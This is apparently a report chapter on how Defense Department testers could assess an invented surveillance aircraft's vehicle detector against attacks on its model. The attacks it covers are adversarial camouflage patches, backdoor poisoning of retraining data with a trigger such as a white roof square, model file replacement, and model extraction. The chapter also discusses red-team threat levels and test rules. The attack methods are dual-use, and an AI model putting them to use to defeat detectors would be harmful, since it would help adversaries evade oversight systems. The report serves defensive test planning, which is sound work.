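*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes an evasion experiment against a vehicle detector trained first on Microsoft COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs, and then on Cars Overhead With Context, a set of overhead images. The researchers designed patches on a computer to disrupt the detector, then examined how well the effect carried over to real cars photographed from the air. They compared a patch on the roof, a patch around the vehicle, and two patches, one on each side of it.

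The patch arrangements beside and around the car matter for the inventory because they leave the vehicle itself unaltered. Testers who check only for strange paint on a launcher would miss them. Simulating weather during patch design did not necessarily make the attack more effective, so a test team should not assume that a patch designed for varied weather is the hardest case.

A weapons program might build a similar detector, since training a general model further on overhead images is an obvious way to save effort. The test is much less like a mission. Its targets are cars rather than missile launchers, which their crews may already hide under nets. The experiment also measures what a detector does with images, whereas the aircraft's crew may see the same launcher in many frames and needs to notice it only once.

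That difference can be large. Suppose a patch hides a launcher in 95% of frames and the aircraft takes 50 frames of it. If the frames were independent, the probability of missing the launcher in all 50 would be 0.95^50, or about 8%. But successive frames show the same patch from nearly the same angle, so they are far from independent, and the true probability could be anywhere from 8% to 95%. Only a test with realistic flight paths would narrow that range.

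Real attackers may use simple methods instead of computed patches. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had manipulated to evade it, using methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. Phishing pages are very different from launchers, but the finding suggests that a test of evasion should include ordinary concealment as well as patterns that take a machine-learning expert to design.

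### Experiments on poisoning

The basic poisoning experiment for image classifiers is still BadNets (Gu and colleagues, 2017), which Vassilev and colleagues describe as the first backdoor poisoning attack. BadNets added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learned to assign that class to any image containing the patch. In later work on face recognition, researchers used physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings as the trigger, so an attacker need not edit the images digitally.

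BadNets assumed an attacker who could change labels as well as images, which is more control than an enemy of the aircraft would normally have. Changing labels at the depot would take an insider or a successful intrusion. An enemy who can only stage scenes for the camera has to rely on clean-label poisoning, which works without control of the labels but typically takes more poisoned images. A backdoor also requires control over what the model sees in use, but an enemy who owns the launchers already has some of that control.

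Research on industrial plants is a closer match for the aircraft's monthly retraining. Operators often retrain a plant's attack-detection software on recent operating data because normal readings drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining period. The detector learns to treat those signals as normal and then misses the real attack.

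Attackers have also tried to poison real systems. Some sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted altered ransomware samples through a virus-sharing platform to make VirusTotal misclassify that family of malware. Both systems updated continuously on data that outsiders sent. The aircraft should be harder to poison because few outsiders can send files to a military depot and monthly batches leave time for inspection. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training.

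How much control the enemy has over the training of the aircraft's model depends largely on where the labels come from. If analysts at the depot examine every image themselves, they may correct the model's mistakes. But if the depot saves time by using the operator's confirmed targets as labels, every launcher that both the model and the operator missed goes into the next training set labeled as empty ground. An enemy who evades the aircraft would then be helping to poison next month's model without entering the depot's network.

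## Deciding whether an attack on a model is a cyber test or a performance test

An enemy can hide a launcher from the invented aircraft by painting a pattern on the launcher or by replacing the aircraft's model file. Either way, the aircraft flies over the launcher without flagging it. But painting a launcher involves no computer, so a program would probably assign that attack to the testers who measure how well the aircraft finds targets, and assign the file replacement to the red team. These groups usually write separate plans and take different measurements, and an attack goes untested if each group assumes the other will cover it.

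### Where the rules put attacks on models

The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems mentions such attacks in several places. Paragraph 3.1.b lists "robustness against adversarial inputs" as one of the performance measures testers should use for a model, alongside accuracy, precision (the share of its flags that are right) and recall (the share of launchers that it flags). Paragraph 3.3.a makes security a factor in judging operational effectiveness (roughly, whether a unit can do its mission with the system) and suitability (roughly, whether the system is dependable and usable in service). It gives the example of minimising vulnerabilities "in contested cyberspace", which sounds like a job for cyber testers. The list of poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction appears in paragraph 3.4.a, under live fire testing.

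The paragraphs also differ in how binding they are. Live fire testing "must" include the attacks named in 3.4.a. Paragraph 3.2.b requires testing of the model but lists what that testing "may include", and the model's performance in the presence of adversarial attacks is one of these optional items. Paragraph 4.1.b requires both operational and live fire test plans to account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, such as "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning". Interrogation and extraction, by contrast, appear only in 3.4.a and the glossary.

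For procedures, the AI manual refers live fire testers to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), which adds little about models. The AI, machine learning and big data row in its table of evolving attack surfaces tells testers to "consider adversarial AI/data attacks (e.g., data poisoning)" and the possibility of altered analytics. "Consider" is weaker than "include", and the table's title calls its contents examples. *DoD Manual 5000.99* also requires tests to represent "AI-based threats" where they are relevant, which most naturally means enemy systems that use AI, not attacks on American models. It allows a separate test plan for each category of threat, but its example categories do not include attacks on models, so a program that divides its plans this way has to decide where to put them.

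DOT&E's 2025 cyber guidebook does not settle the question either. Its planning checklist has one item on AI, which is whether the plan tests it "as applicable". A planner could answer yes just because the team will scan the computer that runs the model. More detailed advice is probably in another document, since webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre for cybersecurity, show separate supporting guides for cyber, software, autonomous systems and AI systems.

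The word "adversarial" adds to the confusion. A cyber tester will think of a red team and a unit on a mission, while a machine-learning researcher will think of altered images and can test a model against thousands of them without either. The Department of Defense (2025) lists "adversarial testing" among the methods in its guidebook on developmental tests of autonomous systems, alongside runtime assurance (checks on a system while it operates) and continuous testing. If a test strategy includes adversarial testing without further detail, both kinds of specialist could approve it but expect different events.

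### Five attacks on the aircraft

The table matches five attacks with the tests that suit them. The matches are inferences from the rules and the aircraft's design.

| Attack | Test that fits | Test likely to miss it | Reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern painted on a launcher | Effectiveness test, with flights over painted and unpainted launchers | Adversarial assessment | Defenders have no intrusion to find |
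| False imagery sent over the data link | Adversarial assessment, with operators and radio specialists | Performance test of the model on stored images | The model works correctly, but the operator sees a false picture |
| Poisoned depot data | Cooperative assessment of the depot, then a performance test of a retrained model | Adversarial assessment of a single mission | The harm appears only after retraining |
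| Replaced model file | Cooperative and adversarial assessments that include the loader | Effectiveness test | Testers fly the approved model |
| Model copied from a captured aircraft | Cooperative test in a laboratory, with the aircraft's computer in hand | Adversarial assessment | Copying the file does not disturb the mission |

It is safer to put the painted launcher in the effectiveness test than under lethality, the other half of live fire testing, because finding launchers is the aircraft's mission. For lethality, Manual 5000.99 requires planners to evaluate how enemy countermeasures reduce a weapon's effect, and its reporting table includes the enemy's "signature management", meaning control over how visible a target is. But these requirements are for offensive systems, and the invented aircraft only finds launchers and reports them. If it passes coordinates to a missile battery, the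 battery's testers may study countermeasures against the missile but not what the aircraft's camera missed.

A cyber plan could also cover the painted launcher if its planners read the rules generously. The manual requires them to state the attacker's access at the start of each test, and one of its three conditions is no physical or logical access. An enemy who paints a launcher literally meets that condition, although DOT&E presumably had a remote hacker in mind. The manual's glossary suggests a narrower reading, because it defines a cyberspace attack as actions "taken in cyberspace".

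False imagery on the data link is an attack on the operator, because the model runs on board and has already examined the real picture by the time the false one reaches the ground station. A planner who classes the attack as an AI problem may send it to a team that runs stored images through the model, and the model will pass. The attack could also fall between cyber and electronic warfare plans, because it arrives by radio but depends on convincing data. Manual 5000.99 addresses this overlap by telling testers to evaluate susceptibility to cyber attacks "in and through" the electromagnetic spectrum. An ordinary jamming test would not be enough, because an operator who loses the video knows that something is wrong, while one who sees plausible video of an empty field may carry on.

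Cyber testers can find out whether an intruder could poison the training data by altering the depot's images, but not how many launchers the next model would miss as a result. To measure that, someone has to poison a copy of the training set, retrain the model and score it on images withheld from the developers. That work needs computers and perhaps weeks, so it fits more easily into the months before the operational test than into the test itself. The retraining test also covers an enemy who poisons the data by staging scenes for the camera, without entering the depot's network.

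Even a thorough cyber plan can easily leave out copying the model. The glossary's definition of a cyberspace attack requires "noticeable denial effects" or manipulation that leads to denial, and copying a file causes neither. The adversarial assessment can also miss it, because testers look for mission effects and the damage from copying comes on later missions. A laboratory team could instead take the computer from an aircraft and record how long the team needs to recover a working copy of the model.

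Testers could then estimate how much the enemy would gain by copying the model from a lost aircraft. One group would design a camouflage pattern with the copied model and another would design one without it, and the aircraft would fly over launchers painted with each pattern. If the aircraft misses 60% of launchers with the first pattern and 40% of those with the second, access to the copy raises the miss rate by 20 percentage points. The difference might be small if the second group trains a good substitute model. In that case, encrypting the model file would protect the mission less than its designers hoped.

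### Why cyber testers might take the lead

The arguments in this and the next two subsections are inferences from the rules and the example, not reports of what officials have argued.

Cyber testers are used to treating the enemy as adaptive. Manual 5000.99 gives cyber test teams "freedom of exploration", within the limits of safety, law and the test plan, so a team that finds an unexpected route to the model store can follow it. The manual also calls for a red team that meets the Department's 2024 red-team instruction. A red team can get permission to break into a depot or tamper with a loader, which image-recognition specialists working alone probably could not. The adversarial assessment also includes real defenders, who may notice that the hash of a model file has changed and restore the approved file before take-off. A laboratory score for the altered model would not reflect that.

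Red teams are used to attacks that either work or do not. One unauthorized login proves that a server is vulnerable, but a missed launcher is only weak evidence that the paint worked, because a model that finds 90% of unpainted launchers misses one in ten anyway. Suppose the aircraft finds the launcher on 18 of 20 separate passes over unpainted launchers and 14 of 20 over painted ones. Chance could still plausibly explain the difference. With 100 passes of each kind and the same rates, 90 against 70, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A red team with a few days on the range is unlikely to collect that much data, and its members may not have the statistical training to plan for it.

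The defenders also have no way to detect or respond to an attack made with paint, so the test would record a failure to detect it. That result would be accurate, but it would not help evaluate their training or tools.

### Why effectiveness testers might take the lead

Armies used camouflage nets and dummy tanks long before anyone trained a model to find vehicles. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires operational tests to cover the full range of natural and man-made environments and of relevant threats and targets expected during the program's life. A test that flew a surveillance aircraft only over launchers parked in the open would already fall short of this requirement. If the program is paying for flights over camouflaged launchers, adding some flights over launchers with patterns computed to fool the model costs relatively little. The effectiveness team will also have the detection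 rate for launchers without these patterns, which is needed to measure how much harm a pattern does.

This argument is strong for paint, decoys and ordinary concealment, but weaker for patterns that an enemy finds by searching for the model's weak points. Testers can buy standard camouflage nets and expect the results to hold for similar nets. But if the model resists all five computed patterns they try, an enemy who searches longer may still find a sixth that works. The effectiveness team therefore needs someone who will keep looking for a pattern that defeats this particular model, which is closer to how a red team works than to testing a fixed list of conditions.

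Effectiveness testers also normally assume they are flying the weapon the program delivered. They have no reason to swap its model file, and doing so without a plan would spoil their data. If they were responsible for testing every attack on the model, the program might carefully measure the effects of camouflage but never test the loader.

A small calculation shows what the program loses if the two teams work separately. Suppose the approved model finds 90% of launchers and an enemy's replacement finds 10%. In the cyber test, the red team gets the replacement onto the aircraft in one attempt out of five. If the enemy tries this before every mission and succeeds as often as the red team did, the average detection rate is

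0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%.

The effectiveness report would give 90%, and the cyber report would record that one attempt in five succeeded. A commander could not calculate 74% from these figures, because neither team measured how the replacement performs. Even the 74% figure would not show that on one mission in five the aircraft would be nearly useless and the crew would not know it.

### Why survivability testing could join the two

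Manual 5000.99 describes survivability as a sequence: whether an enemy can engage the system, what damage follows, and whether the unit recovers. For the replaced model file, testers would find out whether the loader accepts the file, how many launchers the aircraft then misses, and how long the unit takes to restore the approved model. The AI manual also addresses recovery, requiring testers to support monitoring that includes the ability to "revert to prior versions" when a fielded system performs badly. A bad file might ruin one flight if the aircraft can go back to last month's model within an hour, but it could ruin a campaign if the crew has to wait for the next monthly retraining.

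The manual also brings the necessary people together by requiring a working group on live fire testing to include the operational test agency, users and experts on the different kinds of threat, including cyber, electromagnetic spectrum and AI-based threats. The Department of Defense's AI manual requires the larger test team, which the working group is part of, to include experts on learning models and their data.

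Backdoors are the best argument for a joint test. Suppose an enemy poisons the depot's imagery so that the retrained model ignores any launcher with a small white square on its roof. Cyber testers discover that an intruder can alter the images, but they see little harm because the retrained model still finds ordinary launchers. Effectiveness testers get good results because they fly over launchers in the usual camouflage, without the white square. The failure appears only if the cyber testers' poisoned model is tested on a launcher that the effectiveness testers have marked with the square. Manual 5000.99 requires planners to evaluate coordinated attacks such as this one.

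The manual's definition of survivability covers effects on the mission as well as damage, so it is broad enough to include a poisoned model. One objection is that "survivability" is an odd word for this failure, since an aircraft with a poisoned model can return undamaged from every flight and still be useless. A working group whose members have spent their careers on armour and blast might look only for lost aircraft and find none, so someone in the group has to insist that a missed launcher counts.

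### Programs outside live fire oversight

A more serious objection is that some programs do little or no live fire testing. According to DAU's summary of the law, live fire testing is mandatory for covered systems, munitions and missile programs, as determined by DOT&E, with the main emphasis on weaknesses that could cause user casualties. Instruction 5000.98 has replaced the live fire provisions of the older instruction that the summary cites. The invented aircraft carries no crew or weapon. DOT&E could still put it under live fire oversight, but it is a less obvious candidate than a troop carrier.

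It is unclear whether the list in paragraph 3.4.a still applies in that case. The AI manual covers AI-enabled systems on every procurement route, and the paragraph is not limited to programs under oversight. On this reading, the aircraft's testers must still include poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction, but DOT&E does not have to approve the live fire plan. The program's managers could reply that a requirement for the contents of live fire testing does not apply to a program that does none. Both readings seem reasonable, and managers who are short of time have an obvious reason to prefer the second.

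Even on the narrow reading, most of the five attacks remain within the rules for operational tests. Robustness to adversarial inputs covers the painted launcher, paragraph 4.1.b covers the poisoned data, and ordinary cyber testing covers the replaced file and the data link. Instruction 5000.98 also requires every operational test agency to give "equal consideration" to survivability and lethality effects, as applicable, when it evaluates effectiveness and suitability. Copying the model from a captured aircraft is the attack most likely to be left out, because only 3.4.a explicitly requires a test of extraction. That is a poor result for an uncrewed aircraft because, with nobody on board, a commander may send it where it is likely to crash.

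It is probably best for the survivability working group to assign the attacks and for the program to write the assignments into its overall test strategy and its operational test plan. A program without such a group could give the task to its integrated test team. For each attack, the strategy should name one team to find out whether the enemy could carry it out and, if necessary, another to measure how many launchers the aircraft then misses. For the replaced file, these would be the red team and the effectiveness testers. For the painted launcher, the effectiveness testers could do both jobs, with a machine-learning specialist designing the patterns.

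This should cost less than two complete test programs. Manual 5000.99 already requires adversarial tests to be part of integrated or operational testing, and Instruction 5000.98 provides a formal scoring process for deciding whether data from an integrated event can meet operational and live fire objectives. Both groups could therefore get detection rates from the same flights. The effectiveness testers would still need flights with the approved model and untouched links, and these should probably come first so that changes left behind by a red team cannot contaminate the baseline.

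### Generative AI and reinforcement learning

All of this assumes that the AI manual applies to the model in question. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. The exclusion is understandable because these models are harder to test than a detector trained on labelled images, where testers can compare each flag with a known answer and compute a rate. A generative model that summarizes a flight can produce many acceptable summaries and many subtly wrong ones, so testers first have to agree on what counts as an error. With a route planner trained by reinforcement learning, each choice changes what the aircraft meets next, and a test on stored images cannot reproduce that.

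The boundary is unclear because the Department of Defense never defines "other advanced types", and elsewhere in the manual it includes "advanced deep learning techniques" among the models that testers may encounter. A weapon can contain both kinds of AI. If the aircraft's ground station gained a language model that drafted reports from the detector's flags, the manual would presumably still cover the detector, because the exclusion applies to types of AI rather than whole systems. Paragraph 4.1 requires plans to consider each model and the combined results of all of them. But if the language model left a correctly detected launcher out of its report, testers could disagree about whether the failure came from an excluded model or was part of the combined results they had to evaluate.

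An excluded model is still subject to cyber testing, because Manual 5000.99 and Instruction 5000.98 apply to weapons bought through the normal acquisition system and have no matching exception. However, the firm list of attacks in 3.4.a does not apply to it, and the remaining guidance on AI attacks is mainly an instruction to "consider" them. The written requirement is therefore weaker for newer types of AI, although testers have less experience with them and arguably need more guidance.

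Paragraph 4.1.b is hard to reconcile with the exclusion because it lists hallucinations among the conditions that test plans must account for. The glossary defines a hallucination as "generated content" that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, which describes generative AI. A detector that flags an empty field has made a false detection but has not generated content in this sense. DOT&E may have been preparing for a later edition, or the word may be left over from a draft with a wider scope. A cautious planner can treat the word as a reason to test detectors for confident false flags and any generative component the program adds for invented statements.

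The exclusion was still in effect in mid-July 2026. The Department could issue advice on generative models in a guidebook without amending the manual, so planners should check for separate guidance. But a guidebook would not extend the compulsory list in 3.4.a to the aircraft's language model. Until DOT&E amends the manual, a program can include those attacks in the test only by writing them into its own test strategy.

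## Choosing the adversary the red team portrays

Testers who include data poisoning in a test plan must also specify who is doing it. A bribed clerk at the depot and a foreign intelligence service could both corrupt the aircraft's training images, but they would use different methods, and the intelligence service would probably do it much better. Testers call this choice the threat level. It covers at least five things: the attackers' skill, their tools, the time they have, what they already know about the weapon, and the access they start with. The term suggests a single scale, but the clerk has excellent access and may have no skill at all. Describing the attacker only as "advanced" therefore leaves most of these things unspecified.

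### From a range of attackers to an advanced one

In 2014, DOT&E wanted the adversarial assessment to show a system's vulnerability "as a function of an adversary's cyber experience level". Read literally, that calls for several results, ranging from one for a novice to one for a nation state. The difficulty grades for individual techniques could supply these results. The "medium" grade, between "low" and "high", covered techniques that take some formal training and material support but not a high-level attacker. In its fiscal year 2016 reporting on exercises, DOT&E instead described adversaries as nascent, limited or moderate, and said the Department's outward-facing network boundaries had become significantly better at stopping nascent and limited attacks.

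DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OT&E* guidance of May 2018, which followed that April's procedures, states that an advanced cyber threat "is appropriate for all systems". Footnote 4 of the 2025 guidebook sets the same level, so the expectation was not new to program managers.

With one level for all programs, no program can argue that its system would not interest a foreign state. But if an advanced team stops the aircraft's mission, the commander does not learn whether an amateur could have done the same. The grades for individual techniques provide some of that information if the team tries simple methods first. Able attackers often use simple methods when those work, so it makes sense to treat "advanced" as an upper limit on what the team may try, not as a requirement to use sophisticated methods. If the team gets into the ground station with a default password, the commander can see from the record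 that a "low" technique was enough.

These grades don't fit attacks on models well. Specialists may need months to design a pattern that hides a launcher from the detector, which makes the attack "high". But once a state has sent a stencil of the pattern to all its launcher crews, each crew can paint it on with almost no training. Testers would do better to grade the design and the use separately, because a single "high" would make the attack look rarer than it might become.

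### Building the portrayal

A red team is supposed to base its adversary on intelligence about real threats rather than invent one. Under the 2014 procedures, the test plan had to identify the threat the team would portray, and DOT&E's checklist included a check that the intelligence community had validated it. The May 2018 guidance refers planners to the Defense Intelligence Agency's "capstone" assessment of threats to computer networks and to documents that the services have validated for the system in question. At OPTEVFOR, the test director reviews one such document, the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report, with the agency's cyber division during test design.

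A threat report can be out of date by the time of the test, so the team also needs recent intelligence. To choose specific techniques, it can use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques seen in real intrusions, which the non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE groups the techniques by the intruder's goal, such as getting in or avoiding detection. The catalogue also gives red teams and defenders common names for what happened. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a report by the US civilian cybersecurity agency on its red team's attack on an infrastructure operator, has a table mapping the team's actions to the catalogue.

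Suppose the threat report for the invented aircraft describes a foreign service that steals passwords from contractors, and a later update adds that the service has begun tampering with maintenance equipment. The team could select the catalogue's entries for phishing, using valid accounts and spreading through removable media. It would then rehearse them on a spare ground station and a spare loader.

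The method works less well for attacks on the AI model itself. Analysts can validate only what they have evidence for, and evidence of attacks on models inside weapons is presumably scarce or closely held. Many of the case studies in ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue for AI systems, are demonstrations by researchers. A red team that copies only documented enemy behaviour could therefore claim a faithful portrayal without attacking the model.

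An "advanced" adversary should not be limited to techniques that enemies have already tried, at least when the weapon will serve for decades. The Department's AI manual lists poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction without requiring evidence that an enemy has tried them. The red team can include a technique that an able adversary could plausibly develop, as long as the test plan says that this is an assumption. Otherwise, readers of the test report may mistake it for an intelligence finding.

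### Insider, nearsider and outsider

OPTEVFOR requires its test directors to state early, in the overall test strategy, which threats the team will portray, and gives the choices as "insider, nearsider, outsider", which describe where the attacker starts. MCSI's *Designing Threat Emulation Scenarios* (2022) defines an insider as a current employee with authorised access. An outsider has no access. "Nearsider" is a less settled term, but it probably means someone who can physically reach the equipment, or a network next to it, but has no account on the system. This would fit Manual 5000.99, which also describes an attacker's starting point in terms of physical and logical access.

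The table applies the three positions to the invented aircraft.

| Starting position | Example | What the attacker can try at once | What the attacker still has to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A hacker abroad | Phishing the ground station's operators | A first foothold, then a route to the loader or the depot |
| Nearsider | A visiting contractor in the hangar | Plugging a device into the loader or an open network port | A password, or a model file that the aircraft will accept |
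| Insider | A labeller at the depot | Changing the labels on training images | A way to avoid the depot's checks |

The adversary's position and skill are separate choices. If a plan specifies only an "insider", that could mean an unskilled labeller, who might mislabel images at random and do little harm, or a labeller working for a foreign service, who could mislabel only one type of launcher.

The definitions of the three positions also assume that the adversary needs to reach a computer. By those definitions, the crew of an enemy launcher is an outsider because it has no access to the US network, yet it controls what the camera sees. To carry out an evasion attack, the crew needs only a good pattern. Ranking outsiders as the weakest starting position is reasonable for networks but would be wrong for this crew. The plan would be clearer if it also stated whether the adversary controls what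 the sensor sees.

### What red teams have been able to show

DOT&E has reported for about a decade that red teams fall short of the adversaries they are meant to portray. An older report, quoted by Federal News Network, described demand for certified red teams rising over three years while private companies hired their members away. For fiscal year 2016, DOT&E reported that longer red-team operations had found serious vulnerabilities that more than ten years of short exercises had missed. This is good evidence that the length of an operation matters, since the Department's own red teams achieved the improvement on its own networks.

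The workload was already large. In fiscal year 2018, DOT&E monitored more than 70 operational tests with cybersecurity across 38 acquisition programs. The office did not publish how many team-weeks these took, but a rough calculation shows how much longer preparation would add. If each of 70 tests took a team two weeks, plus two weeks to prepare, the total would be 280 team-weeks, or between five and six teams working all year. With three months of preparation for each test, the total would be about 1,050 team-weeks, and the Department would need about 20 teams. Some of the 70 were probably cooperative tests that needed no red team, so both totals would be lower, but the ratio between them would be the same.

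A year later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019) described a "widening gap" between the red teams and nation-state threats, and warned that an assessment without a fully representative threat could give commanders false confidence. Ordinary tests and exercises lasted one to two weeks, but in fiscal year 2021 DOT&E paid for long-running operations at six combatant commands, the headquarters that run US forces in a region or for a particular function. It called these operations more "part-time" than persistent because there were too few planners and operators. Breaking Defense (2022) quoted DOT&E's list of the most frequent gaps from about the same time, which included too little time on the network, limited tools and no planning of a campaign from start to finish. For fiscal year 2022, DOT&E still described the ability to portray nation states as limited, and blamed persistent shortages of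 people and resources.

The latest public account, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* from the annual report for fiscal year 2025, says the Department still needs more trained test personnel, more cyber assessment teams and more red teams to meet growing demand. It also says cyber teams need more expertise in areas such as cloud systems, unusual network protocols and weapons that exchange vital data by radio. DOT&E plans to study which skills the test workforce lacks after recent cuts. The account gives no headcount, so an outsider cannot tell whether the gap has narrowed or widened since 2019.

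As one item on that list, DOT&E wants test teams to know more about "AI and machine learning-based approaches to cyberspace attack and defense". This may do little to prepare them to attack AI-enabled weapons, because the phrase most naturally means using AI to attack and defend networks. Someone could be very good at that without knowing how to design a pattern that fools an image detector. Elsewhere in the same chapter, DOT&E asks for people who can analyse data from AI-enabled systems, but that skill is for measuring a model's failures and is only part of what it takes to cause them.

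DOT&E wrote in the 2022 report that red teams readily evade the defences around a network. Short tests are less likely to show how a patient adversary would stay hidden for months, or what it would do with equipment that the team has no tools for. The May 2018 guidance addresses the second problem by calling for programs to identify the attack capabilities their cyber teams lack and must develop, such as tools for data buses that do not use internet protocols. A program with an AI model could use the same entry to request a machine-learning specialist and the computers to train a substitute detector.

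These additions need funding. OPTEVFOR has run its own red team since a 2019 order to set one up with National Security Agency certification, but its cyber workforce relies on money from the program office whose system it is testing. That office therefore has some influence over how capable an adversary its system faces. This can matter even when the office acts in good faith, because a manager whose aircraft is late and expensive may believe that a team of machine-learning specialists is a luxury.

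### What an advanced attack on the model would take

An adversary who wanted to fool the aircraft's detector would first need images similar to the ones it learned from. A foreign state may find these easier to get than the red team does, because it owns the launchers and can photograph them from its own drones at any hour and from any height, while the American team has to find something that looks like a launcher. In its chapter on test resources, DOT&E says ranges should have enough movable replicas of threat vehicles, with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys. It makes that request for air defence systems, but a test of the invented aircraft would need similar replicas and decoys.

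Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle, because imitating a detector that fits on a small aircraft is unlikely to require a vast computing centre. However, a red team may struggle to get computers approved for storing classified imagery. People with the right skills are harder to find. The team needs someone who can train a substitute model and search it for weaknesses, and someone who knows how paint looks through that camera from several kilometres away, since a pattern that works on a screen may fail in the field.

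Time also limits which adversary the red team can portray. A red team that poisons the imagery has to start at least one monthly retraining cycle before the flights that will show the effect, so the attack cannot fit within a two-week test. Evasion also takes time, because each pattern designed on a computer has to be applied to a real vehicle and then tested with a real aircraft overhead.

A short red-team effort can miss a vulnerability that an adversary with more time would probably find. Suppose each new pattern has a 4% chance of reliably hiding a launcher from the model and takes a week to design and fly. A red team with three weeks has a 12% chance (1 − 0.96³) of finding a pattern that works, while an adversary with 50 weeks has an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰).

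Suppose that before the test the commander thought there was a 50% chance that the model was vulnerable in this way and a 50% chance that no pattern would fool it. If the red team fails for three weeks, the probability that the model is vulnerable falls only to 47%. After 50 weeks of failure, it would fall to about 11%. These numbers are invented, and a good team would learn from each failed pattern, so its attempts would not be independent. But the false confidence that DOT&E warned of in 2019 arises in much the same way, when a team that had little chance of finding a vulnerability reports that it found none.

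DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to close part of this gap with a program called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). The program is meant to create a working AI red team that attacks AI-enabled ground and air vehicles with a combination of physical, electronic warfare, cyber and machine-learning methods. That combination suits the invented aircraft well, since its weaknesses are divided between the camera, the data link and the depot. DARPA's public description sets out the program's aims but gives no evidence that such a team can beat a real weapon's model or that a test agency could borrow it. A planner should treat SABER as research until DARPA publishes a completed assessment.

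### How much to tell the red team

If the red team cannot have a year to prepare, the testers can give it some of what it would have obtained in that time, such as network diagrams, a working account or a copy of the model. For example, they can let the team use findings from the cooperative phase as reconnaissance. The usual objection is that this makes the test unrealistic.

OODA Loop's *Every Cyber Attacker is an Insider* describes a chief information officer who dismissed a successful red-team attack in front of his company's board by complaining that the team had "insider access." That access was a network connection without a password. The team had obtained it in several ways, including a phishing email to an employee's public address and a network port in a building open to the public. In this case, any determined stranger could have gained the same advantage. This is only an anecdote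 about a company, but a program manager with a bad test result would be tempted to make the same complaint.

Realism has benefits that inside knowledge cannot replace. CISA (2024) describes assessments of civilian agencies in which the red team imitates a nation state for a long period without warning the defenders, then works openly with the organisation. This order, the reverse of the Pentagon's, lets CISA measure how long an intruder could stay on the network. In the infrastructure assessment mentioned earlier, CISA's team began with no knowledge of the target's technology and had to research it from open sources, so the exercise also tested what an outsider could find out.

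The argument for giving the red team inside knowledge is strongest when an attack has several steps. Suppose the team must enter the ground network and then reach the loader before it can try to replace the model file, and has an even chance of completing each step in the time available. Starting from outside, it will get to try the file in only one test out of four on average. In the other three, the testers will learn nothing about whether the aircraft would reject the replacement file. If they give the team a loader on the first day, they will find out every time, but they must not report the result as though the team had reached the loader on its own.

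For little money, testers can get some of the benefits of starting both with and without the cooperative team's report. Before opening the report, the red team could spend a few weeks on its own research and write down what it finds. Comparing its notes with the report would give a rough measure of how much an outsider would still have to discover. This is a weaker test than a long covert operation, but it fits an ordinary program's schedule.

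For attacks on the model, it probably makes sense to begin with the best-informed adversary and give the red team the actual model file. If skilled people with the file and enough time cannot find a pattern that hides a launcher, people without the file will probably do no better, and the program can use its remaining flights for something else. If they do find one, the program can then compare it with a pattern designed without the file. Starting with a substitute model is riskier, because a failed attack could mean either that the detector is robust or that the substitute was a bad copy, and the program may have no flights left to find out which.

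## Agreeing the rules of engagement and recording what could not be tested

Before a test, somebody has to grant many permissions in writing, including permission to give the red team the actual model file. The rules of engagement set out what the team may attack, what it must leave alone, when it has to stop and who repairs the damage. Almost every rule that protects people or equipment also excludes something from the test. Planners therefore settle the rules together with the test limitations, which are the questions they will not be able to answer from the test.

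### The planning timetable

In its 2025 guidebook, DOT&E sets dates by counting back from the start of the test. The table combines these with OPTEVFOR's internal dates for Navy programs.

| Time | Event | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| 360 days before | Optional early brief to DOT&E | DOT&E |
| 9 months before, or over 12 for a ship or global network | Latest start of planning | OPTEVFOR |
| 180 days before | Brief on the test concept | DOT&E |
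| About 4 months before | Plan ready for signature | OPTEVFOR |
| 60 days before | Plan goes to DOT&E for approval | DOT&E |
| 45 days before | Program's money for the test arrives | OPTEVFOR |
| About 30 days before | Red team visits the test site | OPTEVFOR |
| Within 30 days after each phase | Data go to DOT&E | DOT&E |

The binding deadline for the final plan, set by Manual 5000.99, is 30 days before the test, but OPTEVFOR treats 60 days as a requirement for programs on the oversight list. The timetable is probably still current. The change record in the Department of War's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) mentions a newer cyber guidebook, version 3.1, but that guidebook's title refers only to developmental testing.

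Planners have nine months to prepare for a test that may last two weeks. According to OPTEVFOR, gathering documents takes more of their time than anything else, and late documents have caused the biggest delays. Planners need network diagrams, software versions, lists of ports and much else. Sometimes the information is proprietary and the vendor never agreed to deliver it.

Appendix B of the guidebook is a checklist for the plan's cyber content. In a Navy plan, that content includes the attack surface, the paths from each entry point to a critical component, the test objectives, the data to collect, the off-limits items with a reason for each, and the limitations. OPTEVFOR wants all of it in one document or enclosure so that the red team does not have to search a master plan for it.

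When the red team visits the site, it looks at cable runs, power supplies and places to plug in. OPTEVFOR notes that people often raise concerns for the first time during this visit. By then DOT&E has had the plan for about a month, so a worried maintenance chief could reduce the scope of a test that officials in Washington thought was settled.

The schedule after the test is also awkward, because DOT&E's analysts may receive the data before OPTEVFOR has worked out what is missing from them. OPTEVFOR's scoring board, which decides which data count and which limitations arose, must finish within 30 days of the data upload, or 45 for a whole platform such as a ship.

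### Targets, forbidden actions and stop conditions

OPTEVFOR keeps two lists of components that the red team may not attack. The team may not scan, address or touch an off-limits component until the test is over. It may pass through a "no strike" component to reach another. For a flight test of the invented aircraft, the flight-control computer would probably be off-limits, and the base's ordinary network switches might be no-strike.

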